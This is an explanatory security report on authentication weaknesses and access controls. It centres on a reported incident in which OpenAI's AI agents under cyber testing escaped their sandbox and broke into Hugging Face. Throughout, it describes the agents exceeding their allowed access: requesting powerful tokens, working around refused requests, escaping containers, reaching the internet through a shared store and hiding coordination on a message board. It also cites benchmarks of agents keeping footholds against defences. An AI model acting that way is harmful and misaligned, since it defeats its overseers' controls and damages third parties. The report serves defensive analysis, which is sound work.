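The 24-hour tokens at Hugging Face show why the service's own permissions matter. The agents requested the tokens from the cluster instead of forging them, so moving the signing key into hardware would have made no difference. The cluster needed a rule to stop an ordinary worker machine from requesting tokens for a far more powerful component.

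Industry rules require the certificate authorities that vouch for websites to protect their signing keys in hardware. Microsoft reported in 2024 that it had moved the signing keys for its consumer and work accounts into hardware and that it replaces them automatically. Smaller issuers often keep the key in a file or a shared secret, as Hugging Face did, because that is the software's default.

Replacing keys regularly protects against thefts that nobody has noticed. An issuer can publish a new public key in advance, start signing with the new private key, and withdraw the old public key once the last token signed with the old private key has expired. If tokens last an hour, the overlap only needs to be slightly longer. Replacing keys every 30 days would have made Microsoft's 2016 key useless years before Storm-0558 used it, but it could have left the agents at OpenAI with a working key for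 weeks. At 160 actions an hour, 30 days allows about 115,000 actions, so an organisation also needs a way to replace a key within minutes and to confirm that every receiver has stopped accepting the old one.

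## Which sign-in checks depend on a human being present?

An identity provider normally signs a token for an employee only after she has signed in. Many sign-in checks assume that a person is at the keyboard, or that an attacker will lose patience. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) quantify several of these assumptions.

### Limits on failed attempts

A password protects an account only if an attacker can't make enough guesses to find the password. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with any one authenticator on an account, such as a password or code generator. The service must then disable that authenticator until its owner registers it again.

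This 100-guess limit works equally well at any speed. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have about a one-in-10,000 chance of including the right one, whether they take ten minutes or a program makes them in a second.

The per-account limit is weaker against an attacker who spreads guesses over many accounts. With g guesses on each of n accounts and a probability p that each guess is right, the expected number of successes is n × g × p. For example, if one employee in 1,000 uses a certain password, trying it once on each of 10,000 accounts should open about ten of them, and no account would record more than one failure. NIST reduces p by requiring services to reject common and previously stolen passwords and to set a minimum of 15 characters when a password is the only factor. A service can also count failures across all its accounts, but it may struggle to decide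 which requests to block if they come from many internet addresses.

An attacker can also gain by persisting, because NIST counts only consecutive failures and recommends clearing the count when the owner signs in successfully. If the owner signs in every morning, an attacker could make almost 100 guesses a day, or about 36,000 a year. That gives a 3.5% chance of guessing a six-digit code within the year if nobody notices the failures.

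Fast software can also exploit the limit to lock an organisation's users out of their accounts. A program that deliberately fails one sign-in attempt a second could lock more than 860 accounts a day, and each owner would then have to go through account recovery.

### Codes and approval prompts

A one-time code from a phone app expires quickly, on the assumption that a thief needs time to use it. NIST requires clock-based codes to change at least every two minutes. The short lifetime stops someone who collects codes to use later, but not software that sits between an employee and the real site and passes on each code as she types it. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a phishing campaign in April 2026 that intercepted sign-ins in real time. This kind of relay needs only ordinary software. It works because, as NIST explains, typing a code doesn't tie it to the session the employee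 meant it for.

A push approval sends a prompt to the employee's phone and relies on her thinking before she accepts it. Attackers have exploited this by sending prompts until the victim approves one to make the prompts stop, which NIST calls "authentication fatigue". NIST therefore no longer accepts prompts that ask a user to compare two numbers and tap "approve", and requires the user to transfer a number from one device to the other. Picking the number from a short list isn't enough, since a random tap on a list of three would be right a third of the time. NIST also recommends limiting the number of prompts since the last successful sign-in, which protects each employee however fast the attacker is.

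### Why passkeys resist phishing

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The employee's phone, laptop or security key (a small hardware device) holds the private key, and the website holds the public one. When she signs in, the site sends a random challenge, and her browser gives the device the web domain of the site she is connected to. She unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key it created for that domain.

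On a look-alike site, the browser reports a different domain, and the device has no key for it, so the attacker gets no usable response to pass on, no matter how fast the relay or how convincing the email. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person signing in).

Security keys usually also require a touch. NIST calls this authentication intent, and it is meant to stop malicious software on a computer from using a key without the owner's knowledge. Software can't press a physical button, so this check requires somebody to be present, though it doesn't show that the person understands what they are approving.

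NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* requires services at the middle of its three levels to offer a phishing-resistant option, and federal agencies must require their staff to use one. The highest level also bars passkeys that a cloud service syncs between a person's devices, because syncing requires a private key that can leave the hardware.

Passkeys protect only the sign-in, so a thief who copies the session token the site issues afterwards doesn't need the passkey. NIST's *Session Management* identifies device-bound session credentials, which work like sender-constrained tokens for browsers, as an emerging fix. Passkeys also don't protect service accounts that never had a second factor, or program credentials like those the agents stole at Hugging Face.

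### Device-code phishing

Attackers can also get around the passkey's protection by having the victim sign in to the real site for them. Device-code sign-in is for devices without a proper keyboard, such as televisions and printers. The device shows a short code, and its owner enters it in a browser on another machine and approves the sign-in. This assumes that the person entering the code also started the sign-in.

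In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a sign-in and sends the victim its code. *AI-Enabled Device Code Phishing Campaign* (2026), an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, explains that the victim enters the code on Microsoft's genuine website. Any second factor the victim uses there works correctly, but the attacker receives the resulting tokens. *What is Device Code Phishing?*, by the security company Huntress, says that introducing passkeys does not automatically block this attack.

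Device code phishing predates the recent AI-assisted campaigns. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) traces one set of attacks on governments, charities and businesses back to August 2024. The codes normally expire after 15 minutes. This limit had protected people mainly because attackers prepared codes in advance, and victims might not open the email for hours. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* reports that a later campaign got around the limit by generating codes on demand.

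By 2026 criminals could rent the whole process. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes a service that combined AI-assisted lures, automated infrastructure and token theft. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) gives the price as $1,500 to start and $500 a month afterwards. An AI assistant read stolen mailboxes to work out who in each company could move money. By Microsoft's count, the service compromised more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations between February and September, or roughly 50 to 60 inboxes a day, before Microsoft helped to take down its infrastructure in September. These figures don't separate the contribution of AI from that of ordinary automation, and attackers could exploit the weakness in the sign-in process without either.

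The method remained in use after the takedown. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) summarises Huntress's findings on a November operation that registered 468 fake devices to 326 identities at 305 organisations. Access through such a device survives a password reset, so the organisation has to delete the device. Similarly, the agents' nodes at Hugging Face could outlast the key used to enrol them.

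AI coding agents may widen the problem, because some of them sign in with device codes. In *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents*, Oren and Edry (2026) used GitHub's command-line coding assistant to show in a laboratory that device code phishing can extend to such agents.

The most reliable defence is to block device-code sign-in for everyone who doesn't need it. Microsoft released a ready-made policy for this in 2025. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* warns that blocking this sign-in method can interfere with device registration. It also reports that about a quarter of customers who had paid for Conditional Access, the Microsoft feature that enforces such policies, had not set it up.

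### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Websites put them in front of sign-in pages, account creation and other actions that automated programs might abuse.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA, including distorted text, sliders and jigsaws. It then added distracting content to the page, made some puzzles harder and, in a further test, accepted an answer only if the model's clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. The table gives average success rates for the three strongest models.

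| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pages, ten kinds | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Cluttered pages, ten kinds | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder versions, five kinds | 62% | 24% | 37% |
| Actions checked as well, eight kinds | 24% | 45% | 26% |

Checking the actions made the largest difference for Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 88% on the same eight kinds without the check. However, the researchers used their own rules, which don't reproduce a commercial website's full defences. The models are also at least half a year old, so current ones may do better.

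Retries make even a modest success rate useful to an attacker. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − (1 − p)³. A 45% success rate becomes 83%, and 24% becomes 56%. *COGNITION* (2025) uses a similar calculation and finds that most recognition puzzles offer little protection once a site allows three attempts. Two kinds, counting dice and matching rotations, remained effectively unsolvable for the models it tested.

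Websites can't keep making the puzzles harder, because people fail them too. Human participants in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) solved 93.3% of a different set of modern puzzles, so about one attempt in 15 failed. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would show only that a person had solved it, and attackers have long paid people to do that.

### Timeouts, locations and typing patterns

NIST sets two limits on how long a session can last before the employee must authenticate again, in case she has walked away without logging out. The overall limit runs from the last authentication, and the idle limit restarts whenever there is activity.

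| Assurance level | Overall limit | Idle limit | Requests at one a second before the overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | None required | 2,592,000 |
| 2 | 24 hours | 1 hour | 86,400 |
| 3 | 12 hours | 15 minutes | 43,200 |

The 12-hour limit is compulsory, and the others are recommendations. The previous edition, which OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels* reproduces, was stricter at level 2, requiring authentication every 12 hours and after 30 minutes of inactivity.

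An idle limit protects an unattended laptop from a passer-by but does not stop software that has taken over the session, because the software can keep the session open by sending a request every few minutes. Only the limit on total session length ends it. NIST recognises part of this problem by telling services not to treat an access token as a sign that the user is present.

Location checks rely on employees usually signing in from a few places and thieves signing in from somewhere else. NIST allows an unexpected location to trigger extra checks but does not allow location to count as an authentication factor. This caution is sensible because attackers can route traffic through ordinary home connections. In the November device-code campaign, the interactive sign-ins usually came through such connections. But the attacker then used the tokens from a new address and country, so a location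 check at that point could still have raised an alarm.

NIST classes typing speed and mouse movements as biometrics, which can support a physical authenticator but not replace it. A program that signs in at superhuman speed is easy to spot, but it can slow down. The action checks by Song and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models are poor at producing convincing movements by default. The checks don't show how well software built to imitate a particular employee would do.

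### Impersonation by email, phone and video

Staff can also let an attacker in after mistaking a message, voice or face for a colleague's. Convincing personal emails used to take time to write, which limited how many people an attacker could target individually. In a 2024 experiment with 101 participants, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails that AI had researched and written. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic ones. The groups were small and clicking a link doesn't necessarily compromise an account, but the AI's emails took almost no human labour.

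Sending email in bulk was already fast. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, or at least six recipients a second. The figure doesn't measure how many of them fell victim to the fraud.

A help desk that resets passwords over the phone relies on its staff to tell an employee from an impostor. Human callers defeated this check before voice cloning was common. In 2023, intruders reportedly got into MGM Resorts, a casino company, after impersonating an employee to its help desk, and the company put the cost at about $100 million. Cloning makes a voice poor evidence of identity. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time, and identified clones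 as artificial only about 60% of the time. NIST does not allow voice matching for authentication.

These resets matter even where every employee has a passkey, because an attacker who persuades the help desk to register a new one doesn't have to defeat the old one. Calling the employee back on a number already on file helps. Letting her recover her account with a second passkey is better, because nobody has to judge whether a caller sounds genuine.

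Video was a stronger check when live faces were difficult to fake. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. The same year, KnowBe4, a security training company, hired a North Korean worker who had used a stolen identity and passed four video interviews. The interviews confirmed that a person was present, but not that he was the person named in his documents.

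Automated face checks also depend on assumptions about the attacker. NIST requires a false match rate of no more than one in 10,000, measured against impostors who make no effort to look like the account's owner. Face recognition must therefore also detect photographs, masks and similar fakes shown to the camera. An attacker can instead feed false video directly into the software, so NIST recommends checking the integrity of the camera and its device. Much of the security then depends on the hardware rather than the face. NIST also prefers that faces be compared on the user's own device, because attackers could use a central service to try many accounts at once.

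### Proving that a person is present

A personhood credential would let someone prove online that they are a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a two-stage system. The user first enrols with an issuer, which checks that they are a person and tries to ensure that nobody enrols twice. The user can then prove to any participating website that they hold a valid credential. They do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. If necessary, they can also prove that they haven't exceeded the website's limit on uses.

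The cryptography should work as well against fast software as against a person, so the hard part is enrollment. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design these systems for users, surveys several existing approaches. Some scan irises or faces, some ask existing members to vouch for new ones, and one uses a test meant to be difficult for machines. That test has the same weakness as a CAPTCHA, and vouching can fail if members vouch for people who don't exist.

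Privacy is one objection. A zero-knowledge proof hides the user's identity from the website, but the issuer may still have seen a passport or an iris. A leak or a government demand could expose any records the issuer kept, and a badly designed system might let issuers and websites combine their data to track people across websites. Keeping less data after enrollment reduces the risk but makes it harder to notice someone enrolling twice.

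Exclusion is harder to fix with cryptography. Some people have no identity documents or suitable phone, can't use a particular scanner, or don't want to give their biometrics to anyone. They lose little if only a few websites ask for the credential, but they could lose access to banking and jobs if banks and employers demand it. Several issuers with different enrollment methods would help, although a person could then obtain one credential from each.

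People can also lend or sell their credentials, or give them to an AI agent, in which case the website receives valid proof of personhood from software. Requiring a fingerprint for each use makes lending less convenient, but the owner can still provide the fingerprint and let a program do the rest. The credential is therefore weak evidence that a person is present at a given moment.

A credential issued only once to each person can limit how many accounts an attacker opens. If a website allows one account per credential, an attacker who wants 10,000 accounts needs credentials from 10,000 people, however many copies of an agent are running. This could help public services that struggle with fake accounts. It would add little to an employee's sign-in, because the employer already knows she is a person and needs to confirm which employee she is.

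## What limits an intruder who already holds valid credentials?

A valid credential gets an intruder past authentication, but each later request still has to pass controls on what the credential permits, where the intruder can connect and what the intruder can run. Several of these controls blocked the agents at Hugging Face. They worked regardless of the agents' speed because they didn't depend on anyone noticing an attack. But the agents often got what they wanted another way.

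### Requests that Hugging Face's systems refused

Least privilege limited what an intruder could do in at least one case. OpenAI reports that one agent used a worker machine's temporary credentials to sign in to a Hugging Face cluster as that machine. The cluster let the agent read details of the machine and the program running there, but blocked its attempts to list other resources or read stored secrets.

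Another agent got further from a similar position by requesting tokens for the storage component. Kubernetes normally lets a machine request tokens for the programs it runs, because the machine has to pass the tokens to those programs. Storage software often runs on every machine in a cluster, so the request may have been within the rules. If so, the limits on the machine's own account were sound but protected little, because the storage software on the same machine had permission to start programs anywhere.

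The table lists this refusal with five others that Delinea collected from Hugging Face's timeline.

| What the systems refused | What the agents did instead | Did the control hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's requests to unapproved web addresses, including the cloud's credential service | Made the worker read its own files, and later contacted the credential service from inside a worker | Yes, but it covered only one route |
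| Wider listings and stored secrets, requested with a machine's credentials | Requested the storage component's tokens | Yes, but a stronger identity was available |
| Changes to cloud resources | Nothing on record | Yes |
| 84 operations on a credential store and cluster keys | Read other secrets kept in the cluster | Yes, for that store |
| Connections to the main site's production database | Read a separate internal database | Yes |
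| Tampering with the CI pipeline | Ran code in an automated test through a draft change | In part |

None of the accounts describes a refused request later succeeding in the same form. When the agents got around a refusal, they used a route the control didn't cover or an identity with broader rights.

Delinea counts five "saves" at Hugging Face, leaving out the refused machine credentials. Four seems fairer, because the list of approved web addresses only delayed the agents, who later obtained the credentials it had kept from them. The refused cloud changes still count. The agents sent the destructive ones in a mode that only simulates the result, but the simulation still checks whether the caller has permission.

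The CI refusal is harder to judge because the accounts seem to conflict. Delinea says execution policies blocked the agents' attempted compromise, while OpenAI says a draft change made the automated tests run an agent's code. Both could be right if the policies protected release builds but not ordinary tests. In Unit 42's ransomware case, rules on who could change configuration files blocked a similar attempt.

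### Network segmentation

Network segmentation limits which machines and programs can connect to each other. If 100 programs can all connect to one another, an intruder in the network has 9,900 one-way connections to explore. Limiting each program to the three others it needs reduces that number to 300.

Griffiths (2026), in *AI-Speed Risk Requires Identity-Defined Reachability*, distinguishes rules about where traffic may flow, such as those a firewall applies between two parts of a network, from rules about who may connect to which service. Under the second kind, a service stays unreachable until the requester passes a check of identity, device and purpose. Griffiths wants most services to be unreachable by default, so that the policy engine only has to evaluate the few connections an identity could legitimately need. Griffiths works for NetFoundry, which sells this kind of network, but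 the arithmetic still supports the argument.

Hugging Face's production database was protected by a private connection and a list of approved addresses, and the agents' two attempts to reach it timed out. The network protection around the company's code repositories was less effective because the stolen enrollment key gave the agents' machines a genuine CI identity. A rule based on identity would have had the same problem. Reducing the damage would have required limiting CI machines to fewer systems on the network.

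A rule can also restrict a credential to approved locations. Hugging Face had no such rule for the cloud credentials that the agents used from outside, but has since committed to enforcing origins more tightly, according to Delinea. Attackers can disguise their location by using home internet connections, but this matters less for servers, because a database that accepts connections only from one data centre will refuse a home address too. The rule doesn't stop an intruder who sends requests from a compromised machine inside the approved network, as the agents could do from 41 workers.

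### Rules on what may run in a cluster

A system can let someone start programs but restrict which kinds. After Kubernetes confirms that a requester may start programs, it checks each new one against an admission policy. The policy can block programs that would control their host machine or access its files.

Because Hugging Face had no policy against such programs, the agents could use the storage component's permissions to take control of 11 machines. In its first statement, Hugging Face said it had added stricter admission controls. These may not be simple to write, because storage software often has a legitimate need for unusual access to the machine. An administrator therefore has to make an exception for it, and an intruder holding the storage component's token may be able to use the same exception.

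Admission policies can also require a trusted signature on a program before it runs. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted program in the company's package store with their own version under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran it. A signature check would have made it less likely that a system would run the replacement, provided the agents couldn't reach the key that signs trusted programs.

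Neither rule helps if a program can break out after it starts. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues that containers, the lightweight packages in which Kubernetes runs programs, don't stop intruders, because flaws in the operating system's core let them escape. On July 19, agents at OpenAI escaped through a publicly known flaw and took over the host machine. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside a virtual machine, which puts a stronger barrier between the code and its host.

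### Limits on outbound traffic

Blocking outbound traffic makes it harder for an intruder to send stolen data out or receive instructions. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then went through the shared package store, which could fetch outside material for programs.

OpenAI had already closed one such route. It rebuilt the store on July 6, removed a shared credential and blocked the vulnerable functions. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day, but agents found a different flaw and reached the internet just after midnight on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

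Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic isolation failure because every agent could reach one shared component that had network access. That description is fair, since the block on direct connections worked but its protection depended on the security of the service OpenAI had exempted from it.

A less obvious exception to network blocking can also let data out. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how researchers at Check Point, a security company, tested the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The environment blocked ordinary web traffic but still allowed the lookups that turn website names into addresses. The researchers used those lookups to carry data out and commands in. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026, and SANS reports no evidence that anyone had abused it.

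Sometimes the intruder uses a connection that the program needs. At Hugging Face, the compromised workers read commands from a dataset on the company's own site and wrote their results there. The workers' job was to process datasets from that site, so a rule that blocked the rest of the internet would have left this channel open. Closing it would have required limits on which datasets a worker could read and write.

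### Three ways to avoid stored keys

Narrow permissions matter less if an intruder can collect a different credential for every system, as the agents did when they read the 136 keys. Avery Pennarun of Tailscale writes that "the big credential vault is the prize" for AI agents. Organisations have three main ways to keep long-lived keys away from the programs that use them. The payroll program's nightly connection to the employee database shows how the three differ.

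With a vault that issues short-lived credentials, the payroll program first proves its identity to the vault and asks for access to the database. The vault checks its policy, then uses its own powerful credential to create a temporary, read-only database account. It gives the program the new account's password, and the program connects to the database directly. The account stops working when its time limit expires.

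An intruder who steals a temporary credential can use it only briefly. Delinea's vault issues credentials for Amazon's cloud that last 900 seconds by default. But the vault then becomes the main target, because it holds the powerful credentials behind all the temporary ones. On July 19, for example, agents obtained tokens for the cloud service where OpenAI manages its secrets.

With a credential-injecting proxy, a payroll program never receives the database password, so an intruder who can read the program's files won't find it there. The program sends its request to the proxy, which checks that the program is allowed to make it, adds the password and forwards the request to the database. The database replies through the proxy.

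The proxy then becomes the central target, since it can use the credentials for every system behind it. Hugging Face's shared access broker carried the same risk. Delinea says that in its proxy product, neither the proxy nor the user's session can unlock a credential alone, which would make a break-in at the proxy less useful. Pennarun claims that Tailscale's proxy, if fully deployed, would have prevented the theft of the 136 keys. That holds only for keys that can be used through the proxy. A key for signing tokens needs a signing service instead.

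With workload identity, the payroll program requests a signed token from the platform it runs on, as a CI machine does when it joins a network by federation. The database, or a cloud service in front of it, checks the token and grants access for a short time, so nobody has to store a database password.

The intruder's main target here is the platform that issues identities, along with the rules that match identities to permissions. Anyone who can start a program under the payroll program's identity can get its access. An intruder may still be able to steal a token, because Delinea points out that a flaw that exposes files can also expose the token Kubernetes gives each program. A short lifetime and a named recipient limit what the thief can do with that token.

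The three approaches can be combined. A program can use its workload identity to authenticate to a vault or proxy, so it doesn't have to store a password just to get other passwords. Workload identity seems best where the receiving system accepts it, and a proxy or vault seems best for older systems that accept only passwords.

Adoption is the main obstacle. Pennarun writes that vaults of this kind take a lot of work to set up and maintain, and that most Tailscale customers haven't yet looked at proxies.

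An intruder who controls the running payroll program can still request anything the program is allowed to have from the vault, the proxy or the platform, so the program's permissions again limit what the intruder can get.

### Does persistent search defeat partial controls?

Agents can keep searching for small weaknesses that work in combination, so Delinea recommends asking what each weakness could be combined with instead of whether an attacker could exploit it alone.

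A simple model shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose an intruder could try n routes to a target, and each has an independent probability p of containing a gap. The chance that at least one is open is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each route has a 5% chance of being left open by a wrong setting, an intruder who gives up after five routes has a 23% chance of finding a way in. One who tries up to 50 has a 92% chance, even though the defender's settings are just as good.

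What happened at OpenAI fits this model well, because agents found another flaw in the package store within two days of OpenAI's repairs. At Hugging Face, a refusal stopped one agent, but the group continued because another agent found a better identity to use.

But search can only find routes that exist. The agents made thousands of attempts over several days without reaching the production database. The model also assumes that agents explore widely, which they don't always do.

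### Results from defended test networks

The best direct measurement comes from *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents restricted access to an already compromised machine. The agents had to keep a foothold after the testers revoked their starting credentials, restarted services or rebooted the machine. The testers ran the same 128 tasks with and without built-in defences, including cluster admission policies, signature checks, isolation and central control of certificates. A task counted as a success if any of three attempts worked.

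| Model | Success without defences | Success with defences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.6% | 10.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.6% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.8% | 5.5% |

The defences cut each model's success by two-thirds to three-quarters. These figures combine the effects of several kinds of control, so they don't show which kind had the largest effect.

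Blocked agents do not appear to search every path. Chen and colleagues found that they often treated a refusal as an ordinary error and repeated the same command with small changes, and seldom switched to another method. Some agents did disable a defence, however.

Relying on this weakness would be risky because these tests allowed three separate attempts, while the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents that shared their discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since.

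Two other studies tested AI defenders that watch for attacks and respond, so their results are better evidence about detection than about permissions. In *ZERO-APT* (2026), an automated attack system succeeded 94% of the time against a defender that detected almost nothing. Its success rate fell to 77% and then 52% as the researchers strengthened the defender. With Claude Code as the attacker in the same tests, the rate fell from 94% to 63% and then 37%. Even the strongest defender detected only about half of the malicious activity.

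*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time on undefended practice networks. With an AI defender, the attacker compromised none of the 15 machines in a simulated military network. In a simulated business network, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed. Because these two results differ, the benefit may not be the same on other networks.

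Evidence on segmentation is more limited. Chen and colleagues also set 65 tasks in which the agents had to cross restricted networks to reach their targets, and success rates ranged from 10.8% to 29.2%. Those tasks differed from the single-machine ones in other ways too, so the lower figures don't isolate the effect of segmentation.

### Independent layers and continuous testing

OpenAI's answer to persistent search is to protect each objective with "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. If every route in the simple model has two independent controls, each with a 5% chance of a gap, the intruder needs both gaps on the same route. The chance that a given route is open, p, falls to 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of 50 routes is open falls from 92% to 12%. A third such control lowers the latter to 0.6%.

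These figures depend heavily on the controls failing independently. If there is also a 1% chance that a single failure disables all three, the intruder's overall chance rises from 0.6% to about 1.6%. The shared failure then accounts for most of the risk, and adding a fourth control that the same failure would disable would hardly help.

Hugging Face's private network and clusters had separate access rules, but these controls weren't independent because the network's enrollment key and the clusters' broker credential were stored in the same object. At OpenAI, the outbound block and the isolation between agents both depended on the same package store.

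The agents at Hugging Face got past one control, kept what they had gained and worked on the next. OpenAI therefore overstates the protection that independent controls give when it says agents would have to get round the whole set "simultaneously". Layered controls help most when an intruder can't keep its gains for long, which is another reason to use credentials that expire and to rebuild machines often.

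OpenAI's new design for high-risk work puts network limits around each sandbox and separate limits around the cluster. It also aims to prevent a compromised program from changing its own limits. This seems to be a direct response to what went wrong, since one layer should still work if the other fails.

Good settings can also become less secure as teams change them. For example, one team adds an exception for a new tool, another gives the tool broader access a week later, and together the changes open a route that neither team intended. Griffiths argues that a quarterly audit is too slow to catch this, and recommends continually comparing the connections systems actually make with the ones the organisation's policy intends. This can reveal a forgotten exception before anyone exploits it.

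OpenAI proposes having its own AI agents attack its defences continuously. The organisation writes down properties that should always be true, such as "no worker can read another cluster's secrets", and the agents keep trying to make them false. If an agent succeeds, it has found a gap that an intruder could also use. The defender benefits from inexpensive, persistent search and can start with inside knowledge of the network.

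The tests can reveal gaps but can't prove that none remain. An attacker may have a stronger model or try something the test agents didn't. Someone also has to fix the gaps, and OpenAI hasn't published figures on how much the testing reduces successful attacks. The test agents also need strict limits, because the Hugging Face intrusion began with agents that OpenAI was testing in a sandbox it believed was isolated.

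## Can detection and revocation keep up?

Permissions limit what an intruder can do with a valid credential, but the organisation still has to end the intrusion. It has to notice the activity, decide that it is hostile, revoke the credentials involved, and wait for every system to stop accepting them. The total time these steps take is the revocation time, which limits how many actions a thief can perform with a stolen token.

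People cause most of the delay in the first two parts. Software can raise an alert within seconds, but the alert has no effect until somebody reads it or another program acts on it. Deciding nearly always waits for a person, who has to rule out innocent explanations and may need permission to shut something down. Revoking sometimes waits for a person too, because a program can end one session immediately but staff usually have to replace a password that many programs share. The last part depends on software, because services may keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires or they are notified that it is no longer valid.

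Rapid7, a security company, argues that many organisations' procedures still assume a pause between the stages of an attack. In the November 2025 cloud intrusion, the attacker got from a stolen credential to administrator access in eight minutes, too fast for most on-call teams to stop. The agents at Hugging Face took more than 12 hours to get from a worker to administrator rights on two clusters, which was long enough for a person to intervene, but nobody did.

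### Alerts before, during and after the intrusion

| Date in 2026 | What the company's staff or systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a shared message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using the board in early July |
| June 27 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop |
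| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring flagged trouble with the package store, which had failed | Staff found that agents had administrator access, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| During the intrusion | Hugging Face's AI-based triage linked signs of an attack | The alert did not reach the on-call team |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | Staff stopped the tests and began removing the agents' access within hours |

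OpenAI noticed the agents' activity on June 27, only a day after they had broken into the package store, but responded badly. The staff who investigated worked out that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they also knew that a security test was running. When a company has told its agents to attack something, every alert has a possible innocent explanation. The agents kept their administrator access for another week, until the store failed under their traffic late on July 4.

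Stopping that one test might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which began on a rebuilt store and used a different flaw. Pausing all such tests until somebody understood the message board would have had a better chance of preventing it. Instead, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, before its incident response leaders knew how significant the board was. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could, with hindsight, have led to an earlier response.

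At Hugging Face, an AI-based system combined signals from several monitoring systems. Delinea quotes the company's timeline as saying that its systems then "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the on-call team". Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* gives the same interpretation of the timeline. noze writes that correlation was missing, but this is probably a misreading, because Hugging Face said in its first statement, on July 16, that correlating the signals had flagged the compromise. In that statement, the company credited AI with finding the attack and did not mention the failure to alert the on-call team.

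The agents first got credentials from a worker early on Saturday, July 11, and their last recorded action came almost 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face's statement, published on a Thursday, says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that staff began responding around Monday. The agents did not read the object holding 136 keys until Saturday evening, so a responder could have prevented most of the damage if the system had linked the signals by that afternoon.

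Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe alert pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week. This helps only if the system rates the alert as severe, which it failed to do in July.

The July 19 alert came six days after the intrusion had ended, and it concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own network. In the first hours of July 20, responders stopped six programs the agents had started, disabled 311 repositories they used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Investigators also found Hugging Face credentials, which showed OpenAI that its agents were probably the intruders. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

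### Telling an intruder from ordinary automation

Behavioural detection, which compares activity with an identity's usual pattern, works badly against fast software when the organisation runs plenty of its own. A rule that flagged fast overnight activity would flag the payroll job and the build servers, and it might still miss agents like those at Hugging Face, whose average pace was slow for a program.

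Even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 non-human identities and each causes one false alarm every 100 days. Staff then receive 100 false alarms a day, and at ten minutes each, checking them takes almost 17 hours. A higher alert threshold reduces this work but also hides cautious intruders. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, says in an article for SANS that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation.

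Failed attempts stand out more. Hugging Face's systems blocked repeated attempts to make its servers fetch forbidden addresses, but Kaspersky says nobody followed up. It recommends raising the priority of blocked requests when their number jumps, since legitimate work rarely produces hundreds of authentication failures on four systems within ten minutes. But a job with an expired password can also fail hundreds of times, and a group of agents can spread its failures over many identities. Failures can also distract investigators. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that thousands of failed attempts concealed the route that worked.

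Some mistakes suggest that an AI agent is at work. Elastic, which sells detection software, lists repeating actions that have already succeeded, following skilled commands with malformed ones, and referring to benchmark tasks. It advises against blocking activity on these signs alone, which is sensible because an organisation's own agents are likely to make similar mistakes.

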